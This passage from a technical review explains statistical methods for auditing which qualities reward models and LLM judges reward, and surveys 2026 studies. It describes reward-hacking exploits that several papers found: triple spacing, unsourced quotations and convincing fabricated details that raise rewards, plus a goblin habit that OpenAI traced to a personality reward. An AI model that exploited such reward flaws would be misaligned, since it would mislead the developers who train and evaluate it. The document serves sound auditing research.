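In many studies, the same judge rates the attributes and gives the verdict. A judge that favours a response overall may also overrate its clarity, friendliness and organisation. Psychologists have documented this halo effect in human raters since at least 1920. A regression that uses the ratings to explain the verdict then reverses cause and effect. For example, a judge might base its verdicts only on accuracy but tend to rate the response it prefers as clearer. Unless the accuracy ratings capture everything behind the verdict, the clarity ratings will help predict it, and clarity will get a positive weight even though making a response clearer would not change the verdict.

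Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in language models that graded student essays on several criteria. Halo was defined as the correlation between a judge's sub-scores that remains after accounting for essay quality and the judge's severity. Scoring each criterion in a separate call lowered median halo across six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models' halo was worse than that of trained human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, as Cao and colleagues did with their attributes. Separate calls reduce halo, but a judge that reads the same two responses again may well form the same overall impression.

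Taking the attribute readings from another source is a stronger safeguard. Cao and colleagues refitted every judge's weights using the majority reading of all 19 judges. The new weights predicted verdicts about as well as the old ones (82.0% against 82.2%) and varied about as much between judges. But individual weights changed considerably. In units of a judge's average absolute weight, harmfulness went from −5.71 to −2.54 and correctness of the final answer from 4.29 to 3.26, while calibration (appropriate confidence) rose from 1.92 to 3.26. Halo could explain the first two changes but not the third. The finding that judges have different priorities is therefore more reliable than the size of any particular weight.

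An outside labeller can still share the reward model's mistakes. Revel and colleagues studied two reward models. On pairs where both disagreed with people, GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with people only 34% of the time. The human labels may have been poor, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may have made the same mistakes in judging helpfulness. Revel and colleagues warn that using language models to assess the alignment of language models risks circularity.

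### Choosing between fitting and editing

Fitting works best when the score is a sum of recorded attributes. *Autorubric* (2026) used least squares to recover the points that teaching assistants gave for each criterion when marking student answers. On three of four questions, the estimates clustered around the true values of 1 and 2 points, with R² of at least 0.985. On the fourth, where the assistants had adjusted 17% of the marks by hand and graded some answers as a whole, R² was only 0.542. Fitted weights also measure causal effects when researchers assign the attributes at random, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with their freelancer profiles.

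Weights fitted to ordinary responses are good enough for comparing judges or choosing which attributes to test by editing. An auditor who has only a log of past scores may have no alternative. Editing is necessary to establish that a reward model rewards an attribute such as length, rather than something correlated with it. It is also necessary for combinations of attributes that are rare in existing data. If only 1% of 5,000 pairs set an accurate answer against a flattering one, there are only 50 pairs for estimating how the judge weights accuracy against flattery.

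Fitted weights, like an exchange rate, may describe an inconsistent judge poorly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models for numerical judgements of people's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. The answers departed substantially from even the best-fitting utility function, which assigns each option a single value. Checking how well the weights predict verdicts on new pairs guards against this problem, but not against omitted variables or halo effects.

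After their regression, Revel and colleagues had another language model change the tone, but not the meaning, of a random 1% of the pairs, then relabelled the results. The second reward model's agreement with people fell by about three percentage points. Of the features they examined, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the model would stop agreeing with people rose by 13%. Changes in eloquence had no detectable effect, although eloquence had a fitted weight of 0.81. That weight could still be right, because the experiment counted only reversals of preference in a small sample.

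## Sampling error, measurement error and multiple tests

An experiment with too few pairs can miss a real effect. Revel and colleagues' test of eloquence may have had too few. An estimate's standard error, the typical amount it would vary from one sample of prompts to another, shows how large a weight the experiment could have missed.

### Why paired differences are more precise

An original response and its edited version answer the same prompt and share most of their text, so their scores tend to be high or low together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it applies equally to two versions of a response:

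variance of the average difference = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

A and B are the scores of the two versions, and n is the number of pairs. If the originals came from different prompts than the edited responses, the covariance would be zero.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 across prompts, and the scores of the two versions correlate at 0.98. The differences within pairs then have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.4/√200, or about 0.03. Comparing 200 edited responses with 200 unrelated originals would give a standard error of 0.2, so the auditor would need 50 times as many responses to match the paired design. Much of the gain from pairing comes from cancelling c(x), the arbitrary amount added to every score on the same prompt.

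### Pairs that share a prompt

The formula assumes that the n pairs are independent. If an auditor edits five responses to the same coding question, a reward model that scores one of them higher for having bullet points will probably do the same for the other four. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their differences, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the formula gives. At five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3, so 500 pairs provide about as much information as 167 independent ones.

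A clustered standard error allows for this. The auditor subtracts the overall average from each difference, adds up the results within each prompt, squares the totals, and sums them over all prompts:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over prompts of (Σ within the prompt of (difference − average))²)

Miller found that the clustered standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times the naive one. An alternative to the clustered formula is to repeatedly draw whole prompts at random, with all their pairs, and recompute the estimate each time. Kaplan (2026) does this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* for questions that each come in six paraphrases.

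### Judges that change their minds

A conventional reward model gives the same text the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. LLM judges are less stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models each compared the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. The two responses in each pair were closely matched, as they are in counterfactual pairs.

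Lowering the sampling temperature makes a judge's verdicts more consistent, but some still change between runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature 0, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

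Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a judge's probability of preferring the edited response is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across pairs, those probabilities have a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0 the judge rounds each one to 0 or 1, which raises the variance between pairs to 1/4, and repeating the judgments will not reduce it. Reading the judge's probabilities for its possible verdicts, where the service provides them, removes the noise between repeats without raising the variance between pairs.

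If the auditor scores each of n pairs K times, the variance of the average is

(ω² + σ²/K) / n

where ω² is the variance of the true differences between pairs and σ² is the noise in measuring one pair once. For a fixed total of n × K measurements, this is smallest when K is 1, so a new pair is worth more than a repeat. Repeats make sense when pairs are expensive to write. If writing a pair costs c times as much as scoring it once, the best K is √(c × σ²/ω²). With equal variances and c at 9, that means three repeats.

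Yagubyan found that a judge needed 11 repeats on average for its majority verdict to match the 50-repeat verdict with 95% probability. That figure matters for getting the right verdict on each pair, but an auditor estimating an average weight needs far fewer repeats. Ayyagari similarly found that the precision of model rankings depended mainly on the number of prompts.

### How many pairs to test

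The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)² = (2.80 / d)²

where d is the average paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences. This d reflects consistency as well as size. A compliment that adds between 0.05 and 0.15 to every score has a much larger d than one that adds 3 to some scores and subtracts 2.8 from as many others, although both add 0.1 on average.

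Testing many qualities requires more pairs. If an auditor tests ten qualities that all have zero weight, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.81:

| Effect size d | Pairs for one test | Pairs for each of ten tests, with Bonferroni |
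|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 333 |
| 0.1 | 785 | 1,331 |

These are numbers of independent pairs, so an auditor with several pairs per prompt has to multiply them by the clustering factor.

A sample of 196 pairs is enough to detect an effect but not to measure it precisely. If the estimated d is 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.34. The auditor would know that the reward model rewards the quality, but not whether the weight is a third of the estimate or nearly double it. Measuring the weight to within 20% either way would take about 2,400 pairs.

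Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than a screening exercise may need. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects that an auditor declares significant. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/L, and accepts the first k effects. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.018, and the rest exceed 0.05. Bonferroni accepts only the two below 0.005, while Benjamini-Hochberg accepts all four, because 0.018 is below 0.05 × 4/10 = 0.02.

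Either correction has to count every test the auditor ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects over all comparisons, not only those an analyst chooses to report.

### Reward Auditor

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, combine several of these methods to test whether realistic changes to a prompt or response make a reward model less sure of the right answer. They start from prompts with one preferred and one rejected response, then proceed as follows:

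1. Calculate the model's confidence in the preferred response, M = σ(R(x, preferred) − R(x, rejected)).
2. Perturb the prompt or the responses and calculate the new confidence, M′.
3. Take the loss M − M′ for each item. The effect size is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses.
4. Flip the sign of each loss at random, recompute the t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error), and repeat this B times. If c of the results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).
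5. Correct for the number of perturbations with a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that treats prompt and response perturbations as separate groups.

If a perturbation has no systematic effect, a loss of 0.06 on some item is as likely as a gain of 0.06, so flipping the signs of the losses shows what chance alone would produce. For example, if five losses are 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.04 and −0.02, only two of the 32 possible patterns of signs give an average at least as high as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. The method assumes that losses would be symmetrical around zero if the perturbation had no systematic effect, which is a stronger condition than an average of zero. It doesn't require losses to follow a normal distribution, and Zang and colleagues show that they often don't. With several hundred items, an ordinary t-test would usually give much the same answer.

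Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value prevents it from being zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that if researchers test 30,000 genes that have no effect, using 1,000 permutations each and the simpler formula c/B, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero and remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. With the corrected formula, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so more tests require more permutations. An audit of 26 models under ten perturbations involves 260 tests, and with a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level, each test would need at least 5,199 permutations for any result to be significant.

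The last step changes the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for perturbation i from 0.05 × k/L to 0.05 × k/(L × w_i), where w_i is the estimated probability that the perturbation has no effect. If half the response perturbations seem to have real effects, w_i for that group is 0.5 and its thresholds double, which makes weaknesses easier to detect in a group where they are common.

### What the audit of 26 reward models found

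Zang and colleagues applied ten perturbations to 26 reward models. Five changed the prompt: added quotation marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five changed the responses: synonyms, greater length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with length and formatting.

On chat prompts, they report that 21 of the 26 models had weaknesses on both the prompt and the response side. However, their results table shows significant losses on both sides for only 15 models, on the response side alone for seven, and on neither side for four. Changes of language and wording did the most damage. According to the table, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models and synonyms that of 20, compared with 13 for a random link and four for greater length. The models were much more robust on mathematics and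 code.

Other evidence suggests that wording matters more than it should. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that changes that preserved the meaning or ranking of responses sharply lowered the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to below chance.

The perturbations in *Reward Auditor* sometimes change more than the quality they are named for. In one published example of lengthening a response, the original correctly works out that the 23rd of a month falls on a Tuesday, but the longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday. In the synonym example, the original calls a pork dish "roast beef" and the new version corrects this. Two examples are too few to show how common such changes in accuracy are, but a reward model should react to them, and the test doesn't correct for off-target changes.

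A loss of confidence also doesn't measure effective weight, because the response perturbations apply to both the preferred and the rejected response. If a reward model adds 0.5 to any response in Markdown, both scores rise by 0.5 and the gap between them stays the same, so the test shows no loss of confidence even though the weight is large. To estimate the weight, an auditor would have to reformat only one of the two responses.

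The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't detect gains in confidence. On chat prompts, formatting had an effect size of −0.489 on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that confidence rose. The test doesn't flag this result, though a loss of the same size would have been one of the worst for formatting. Zang and colleagues defend the choice by saying that they are looking for vulnerabilities, and they do find that larger losses are associated with poorer results in training. An auditor estimating weights needs a two-sided test, because a quality that unduly raises the score matters as much as one that lowers it.

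### Errors in measuring the change

So far the uncertainty has come from the scores. An auditor also has to measure how much each edit changed the quality, and errors there do something worse than widen the confidence interval. They shrink the estimated weight towards zero, an effect called attenuation. If the errors are random and unrelated to the true changes, a regression of score differences on measured changes gives, on average in large samples,

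estimated r_i = r_i × Var(Δq_i) / (Var(Δq_i) + Var(error))

The fraction is the reliability of the measurement. More pairs do not bring it any closer to 1.

Attenuation can change the order of the weights, because some qualities are harder to measure than others. Suppose a reward model's true weights are 0.5 on accuracy and 0.4 on length, each per standard deviation. Software counts words exactly, but a language model rates changes in accuracy with a reliability of 0.6. Accuracy then appears to have a weight of 0.3, which is less than the weight on length. If the two qualities are correlated, the estimated weight on length will also include some of the effect of accuracy.

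If two raters independently assess the same changes, the correlation between their ratings is an estimate of the reliability. Dividing an estimated weight of 0.3 by a reliability of 0.6 recovers the true weight of 0.5, but also makes the standard error two-thirds larger. If the raters are two language models, they may make the same mistakes, so that their correlation overstates the reliability and the correction is too small.

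An auditor who tests one kind of edit at a time can avoid most of this by dividing the average change in score by the average measured change in the quality, since random rating errors largely cancel out in an average. Dividing within each pair and then averaging is risky because a pair with a measured change near zero can dominate the result. For a quality that is either present or absent, the equivalent error is a failed edit. If a tenth of the rewrites meant to remove flattery leave it in place, the estimated effect will be a tenth too small.

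### The weight that ranks first

Audits tend to emphasise the largest weights, and the largest estimate in a set is usually too large. If ten qualities all have a true weight of 0.20, and each is estimated independently with a standard error of 0.10, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.35. A second audit would probably find a smaller weight for whichever quality ranked first, because its rank was partly due to chance.

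Selecting only significant results has a similar effect. With 50 pairs, an estimate must exceed 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true d is 0.2, a significant positive result therefore overstates it by at least 39%.

The simplest remedy is to rank the qualities on half of the prompts and estimate the leading weights on the other half. If there are too few prompts to split, the auditor can shrink all the estimates towards their average. For example, if the estimates have a variance of 0.02 and each has a squared standard error of 0.01, noise accounts for half of the variance, so each estimate should move halfway to the average.

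The ranking also needs a margin of error. Redrawing the prompts at random and repeating the ranking a thousand times shows how often each quality comes first. Ayyagari did something similar for a leaderboard of ten language models and found that, with the main judge, between four and six of the nine adjacent pairs were statistically indistinguishable. An audit of ten qualities may likewise be able to separate only the top few from the bottom few.

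### Intervals for ratios

Verdicts alone reveal only ratios between weights, and a ratio combines the uncertainty of both of its parts. For independent estimates, a common approximation is

(standard error of ratio / ratio)² = (standard error of r_i / r_i)² + (standard error of r_j / r_j)²

Suppose an auditor estimates the weight on flattery at 0.6, with a standard error of 0.06, and the weight on accuracy at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.2. The ratio of flattery to accuracy is then 0.6, with a standard error of 0.13 and a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.86.

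This interval is symmetrical, but the uncertainty isn't, because a ratio grows quickly as its denominator gets smaller. Fieller's method accounts for this by testing each possible ratio ρ and keeping those for which r_i − ρ × r_j is not significantly different from zero. In the same example, it gives an interval of 0.40 to 1.01. This includes 1, so flattery may count as much as accuracy, which the approximate interval ruled out.

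If the weight in the denominator is not significantly different from zero, Fieller's interval is unbounded, which correctly reflects how little the data constrain the ratio. An auditor who expresses every weight relative to one quality should therefore choose a quality with a large and precisely estimated weight. Length is easy to measure, but its weight may be close to zero if the reward model's developers have worked to remove length bias.

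### Showing that a weight is negligible

A non-significant result doesn't show that a weight is zero. An estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.10 isn't significant, but its 90% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21.

Equivalence testing requires the auditor to show that a weight is negligible instead of assuming so by default. The auditor chooses in advance a margin within which a weight would be too small to matter, and calls the weight negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval falls inside that margin. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. With a margin of 0.10 either way, the estimate of 0.05 is inconclusive. An estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 would be statistically significant but negligible, since its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08.

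Kaplan uses equivalence bounds to study whether fine-tuning changes a language model's behaviour. When the test detects no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. The method also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. An auditor of reward models could do the same by running neutral paraphrases through the whole procedure. If paraphrasing appears to have a weight, something is wrong with the edits or the analysis.

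An equivalence test covers only the average that the auditor tests. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that an overall score across seven dimensions of alignment did not change, even though two of the dimensions shifted clearly. Prompts on which a weight is likely to differ therefore need a separate test.

The margin should depend on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(reward difference / β). With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.10 multiplies the odds by 2.7, which is too large to call negligible. A difference of 0.04 multiplies them by 1.5, and a difference of 0.01 by 1.1. Narrow margins require large samples. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the true weight is exactly zero, an auditor needs about 860 independent pairs for an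 80% chance of establishing that the weight is within 0.04 of zero, and about 13,700 for the same chance of establishing that it is within 0.01.

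## Finding qualities that nobody thought to test

A perturbation experiment measures only the qualities an auditor chooses to test, and few auditors would have chosen mentions of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how several of the company's models began to habitually mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average other response.

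To find the cause, OpenAI took outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared their rewards with those of outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with these words, with positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure is a share of datasets, not responses, and doesn't measure the size of the uplift. OpenAI also didn't edit the outputs, so the ones with these words may have been more playful in other ways, and the Nerdy prompt called for playful language. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in otherwise identical outputs would have tested whether the reward favoured the word itself.

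The audit also began only after the behaviour had appeared. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an efficient way to trace such a habit by measuring how common it is at a few widely spaced points in training, then looking more closely at the interval where it starts to increase. This worked in three cases, mostly involving wording or structure. But it requires a policy that has already learned the habit, whereas researchers can search the reward model's preferences before training a policy.

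### Starting from differences between responses

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) began without a list of qualities to test. They collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of responses. They then converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with only a few features at a time, reduced these differences to 32 features. GPT-5.1 described each feature after reading the five pairs in which it was strongest, and a second model tried to apply the description to 100 other pairs. The descriptions of 18 features passed this test.

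One of these features was a focus on concrete structures and measurable processes instead of flexibility and uncertainty. All three judges favoured it, while human raters tended to disfavour it. An auditor would be unlikely to list it in advance.

The 32 features predicted the judges' verdicts only modestly, scoring between 0.61 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained to predict the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those 32 had reliable descriptions. Much of what separates winners from losers can therefore be detected but is hard to name. The named features are only correlated with the verdicts, so they are candidates for testing and not yet estimates of effective weights.

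### Writing a rubric that imitates the reward model

At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, searched for a complete rubric instead of separate features. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), looks for written criteria that lead an LLM judge to the same preferences as the reward model. It minimises the average over prompts and pairs of

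KL(P_reward model(y preferred to y′ | x), P_judge(y preferred to y′ | x, rubric))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between two predictions about which response will win. Suppose the reward model gives the flattering answer to the discount question a 60% chance of winning. A judge that gives it 55% has a loss of 0.005, and a judge that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.31, although both pick the same winner. The rubric therefore has to reproduce the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

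ARGO repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. A fixed judge applies each rubric to a set of pairs, and the rubric earns a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. Feedback on what worked and what failed goes into the writer's next prompt.

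Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on the preferences of two populations. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. A leading rubric for Population A described concrete deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and favoured accepting the user's premise. One for Population B penalised invented details and menus of options, and favoured refusals under 60 words. The two populations also judged different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't come from the raters' tastes alone.

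For Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences reached about 76% agreement on new pairs, against about 64% for rubrics trained on the raters' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. If agreement here means agreement with the reward model, as in their main results, the rubrics trained on its labels also had a built-in advantage. The judge still disagrees with the reward model on about a quarter of pairs, so the rubric only partly describes what the reward model prefers.

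Some rubrics for Population B, from the middle of training, included percentages. One gave 30% to fulfilling the task, 20% to accuracy, 15% each to following instructions and to conciseness, 10% to clarity, and 5% each to tone and safety, with adjustments for creative or sensitive prompts. These percentages are instructions that happened to reproduce the reward model's choices, not its effective weights. They have no units, so 20% for accuracy doesn't specify how much one factual error lowers the score. A judge also may not follow them. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, a rubric moved the smallest judge's fitted weights away from their target.

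The percentages also depend on how the judge itself weights qualities. If it weights accuracy more heavily than the reward model does, the best-matching rubric may have to understate accuracy to compensate, and the percentage would partly reflect the difference between the two models. ARGO can't separate qualities that usually occur together, because it never edits a response. Later rubrics dropped most of the explicit weights and matched the reward model better, so the percentages weren't necessary for reproducing the reward model's choices.

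ARGO's results are more useful as hypotheses. An auditor could test the preference for accepting the user's premise by writing pairs of responses that differ only in whether they question that premise, then measuring the change in score.

### Learning to explain a gap in scores

RewardExplainer includes such edits in its search, testing each explanation by adding and removing the behaviour it names. He and colleagues first trained a small language model to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs. The model then proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4 mini made the edits needed to test them.

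Explanations that passed in both directions became the preferred examples in a further round of training, and others became the rejected ones. The finished explainer can propose behaviours for a new pair without running any edits.

This further round raised the explainer's pass rate with FsfairX from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. The best results for two other reward models were 41% and 45%. An edit that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests about 25% of the time, so the improvement is real, but a typical proposal still needs to be confirmed separately.

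A proposal can also pass its test for the wrong reason. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and a low-scoring response says confusingly that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly" but cannot naturally fly. To test whether the reward model favoured direct answers, the rewriter added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the new opening also made the response more accurate.

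He and colleagues then used the explanations to repair reward models. They looked for behaviours that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human raters. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspect behaviours: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o added each behaviour to rejected responses from an existing preference dataset. A second check kept only pairs in which the chosen response was still better and didn't have the behaviour.

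The researchers fine-tuned each reward model on an equal mixture of these targeted pairs and general preference data. They fine-tuned a control version on the same total amount of general data. The table gives average scores on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial tricks.

| Reward model | Before | General data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
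| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

General data alone produced 60% to 71% of each gain. The targeted pairs made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where FsfairX rose from 62.6 to 70.4, while the control reached 65.1. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, changed by less than two points. The repair results support the claim that the search found real faults in the two older models, but the evidence for the Skywork model is weak.

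### Evolving a list of suspects

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) looked for qualities that a reward model favours and a capable LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. Wang and colleagues studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 20 topics, with synthetic prompts for each. A language model read responses with their scores and proposed qualities that might explain the differences in score. They reversed the scores it was given, so that features of high-scoring responses looked like faults.

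Another model edited responses to add each quality. The researchers kept the qualities that most raised the reward while lowering the judge's opinion, asked a language model for variations on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. One line of descent started with a typing error in a single response:

| Round | Quality added | Average change in reward | Judge's preference for the edited version |
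|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

On new prompts about politics, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which model wrote the edits. The search also found that, in answers about invented events, unsourced quotations attributed to an official raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

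In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to LLM judges. They started with seven known biases and had a larger model rewrite the worse response in each pair to exploit one of them. When the judge chose the wrong response, they asked it to explain its choice in more depth, and the larger model looked for new biases in the explanation. They found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges.

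Those counts are probably too high. Lai and colleagues followed good practice by searching on one benchmark and testing candidates on another, but they accepted any bias that raised the judge's error rate at all. A candidate with no real effect would pass about half the time by chance. The accepted biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, which suggests that many are real, but the researchers measured that average on the same pairs they had used to select the biases, so it is probably too high as well. In three judges, a single round found 11 to 14 biases using a quarter of another dataset and 21 to 27 using all of it. Some of the extra biases may be false alarms.

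### Search on one set, confirm on another

An auditor should treat every quality a search finds as a candidate, finalize the list, and then run a perturbation experiment on prompts not used in the search. The auditor should correct for the number of candidates and, where possible, use double rewriting. They should report the weights estimated on the new prompts, because the search selects qualities whose estimates happened to be large.

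Wang and colleagues came close to this procedure. They screened the candidates left from their search on separate prompts with a strict correction for multiple tests, removed duplicates by hand, and fixed a list of 17 biases before testing them on a third set of prompts. Ten passed for both the reward model and the judge. But they compared rewrites with unedited originals, so general polish could have contributed to some of the gains.

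Their results also show why confirmation needs new rewriters as well as new prompts. GPT-5 mini wrote all the edits during the search, and two other models also wrote edits for the later tests. For one candidate, using long bullet points when suggesting TikTok videos, GPT-5 mini's edits raised the reward by 6.37 points, but the other two models' edits raised it by only 0.27 and 0.99. The search had probably found an effect of how GPT-5 mini made the change.

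Confirmation removes false discoveries but can't recover qualities that the search missed, and rare qualities are easy to miss. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, their search was most likely to propose the right quality if a substantial share of the sampled responses had it and a substantial share lacked it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues similarly distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. If no sampled response mentions a goblin, the scores can't show whether the reward model favors goblins. Sampling from several policies, and from later stages of training, gives the search more varied responses to examine.

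A search that relies on a judge also misses faults that the judge shares or doesn't penalize. Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the Skywork model's reward by about 0.9 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no preference, so the search didn't count the phrase as a bias. An auditor estimating effective weights would still want to list it, since a policy could learn to add it to every answer. It is better to search for anything that changes the reward and decide afterwards whether people value it.

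The choice of topics matters too. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.4 points when users asked for agreement with a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 3.7 points when they asked for a workplace email. A search confined to emails would have missed the preference, and one that averaged over all topics might have found almost no effect. Wang and colleagues' final list covered only seven of their 20 topics, and they don't claim to have searched the other 13 exhaustively.

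Even a confirmed quality may be described too narrowly. After seeing the result for unsourced quotations, Wang and colleagues tested the broader category of plausible but false details about the invented event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points, about twice as much as adding the quotation. An auditor who stopped at quotations would have measured a real effect but missed the larger problem, that the reward model gave higher rewards to convincing fabrication.

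## Checking the estimates against a reward model's internals

An auditor who downloads an open reward model can read every number it computes to produce a score and compare the black-box estimates with those numbers. Open access also seems to allow the shortcut that Wang and Huang suggest, computing r_i by automatic differentiation.

### What a gradient measures

Automatic differentiation computes how fast a program's output changes with any number that enters the calculation. The numbers that enter a reward model aren't qualities, however. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a typical model with eight billion parameters, so a 200-token response yields 819,200 slopes. None of them is the slope for accuracy or flattery. The chain rule shows what is missing:

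r_i = Σ_j (∂R/∂h_j) × (∂h_j/∂q_i)

Here the h_j are the numbers that encode the text at some stage of the calculation. Software computes the first factor exactly. The second factor is how much each h_j changes when quality i rises by one unit and everything else stays fixed. The auditor can't compute this from the model alone and has to estimate it from example texts that differ in quality i, which brings back the problem of making clean edits.

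### Concept directions

A concept direction is an estimate of that second factor. Fein and colleagues calculate one by running two sets of examples through a reward model. For uncertainty, one set contains direct answers and the other contains the same answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. They average the final hidden state h (the list of numbers from which the model computes the score) over each set, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. The slope of the reward along this direction v is a gradient for a named concept. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using such slopes to measure a model's sensitivity to each concept.

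To draw a dose-response curve, an auditor adds α × v to the hidden state, lets the model finish running, and records the score for several values of α. This is a perturbation experiment inside the model, with v as the edit and α as its size. It needs no rewriter once v is known, and it allows doses that nobody could write as text, such as half the shift in the hidden state that a compliment causes.

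The stage at which the auditor adds v matters a great deal. Most reward models end in a linear step, R = u·h + b, where u is a fixed list of weights. If the auditor takes the direction from counterfactual pairs at this last stage, then

u · (average h of edited responses − average h of originals) = average score of edited responses − average score of originals

The right-hand side is the black-box estimate from a single rewrite, so the internal calculation gives the same number, including the effect of every off-target change the rewriter made. The two methods must agree arithmetically, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

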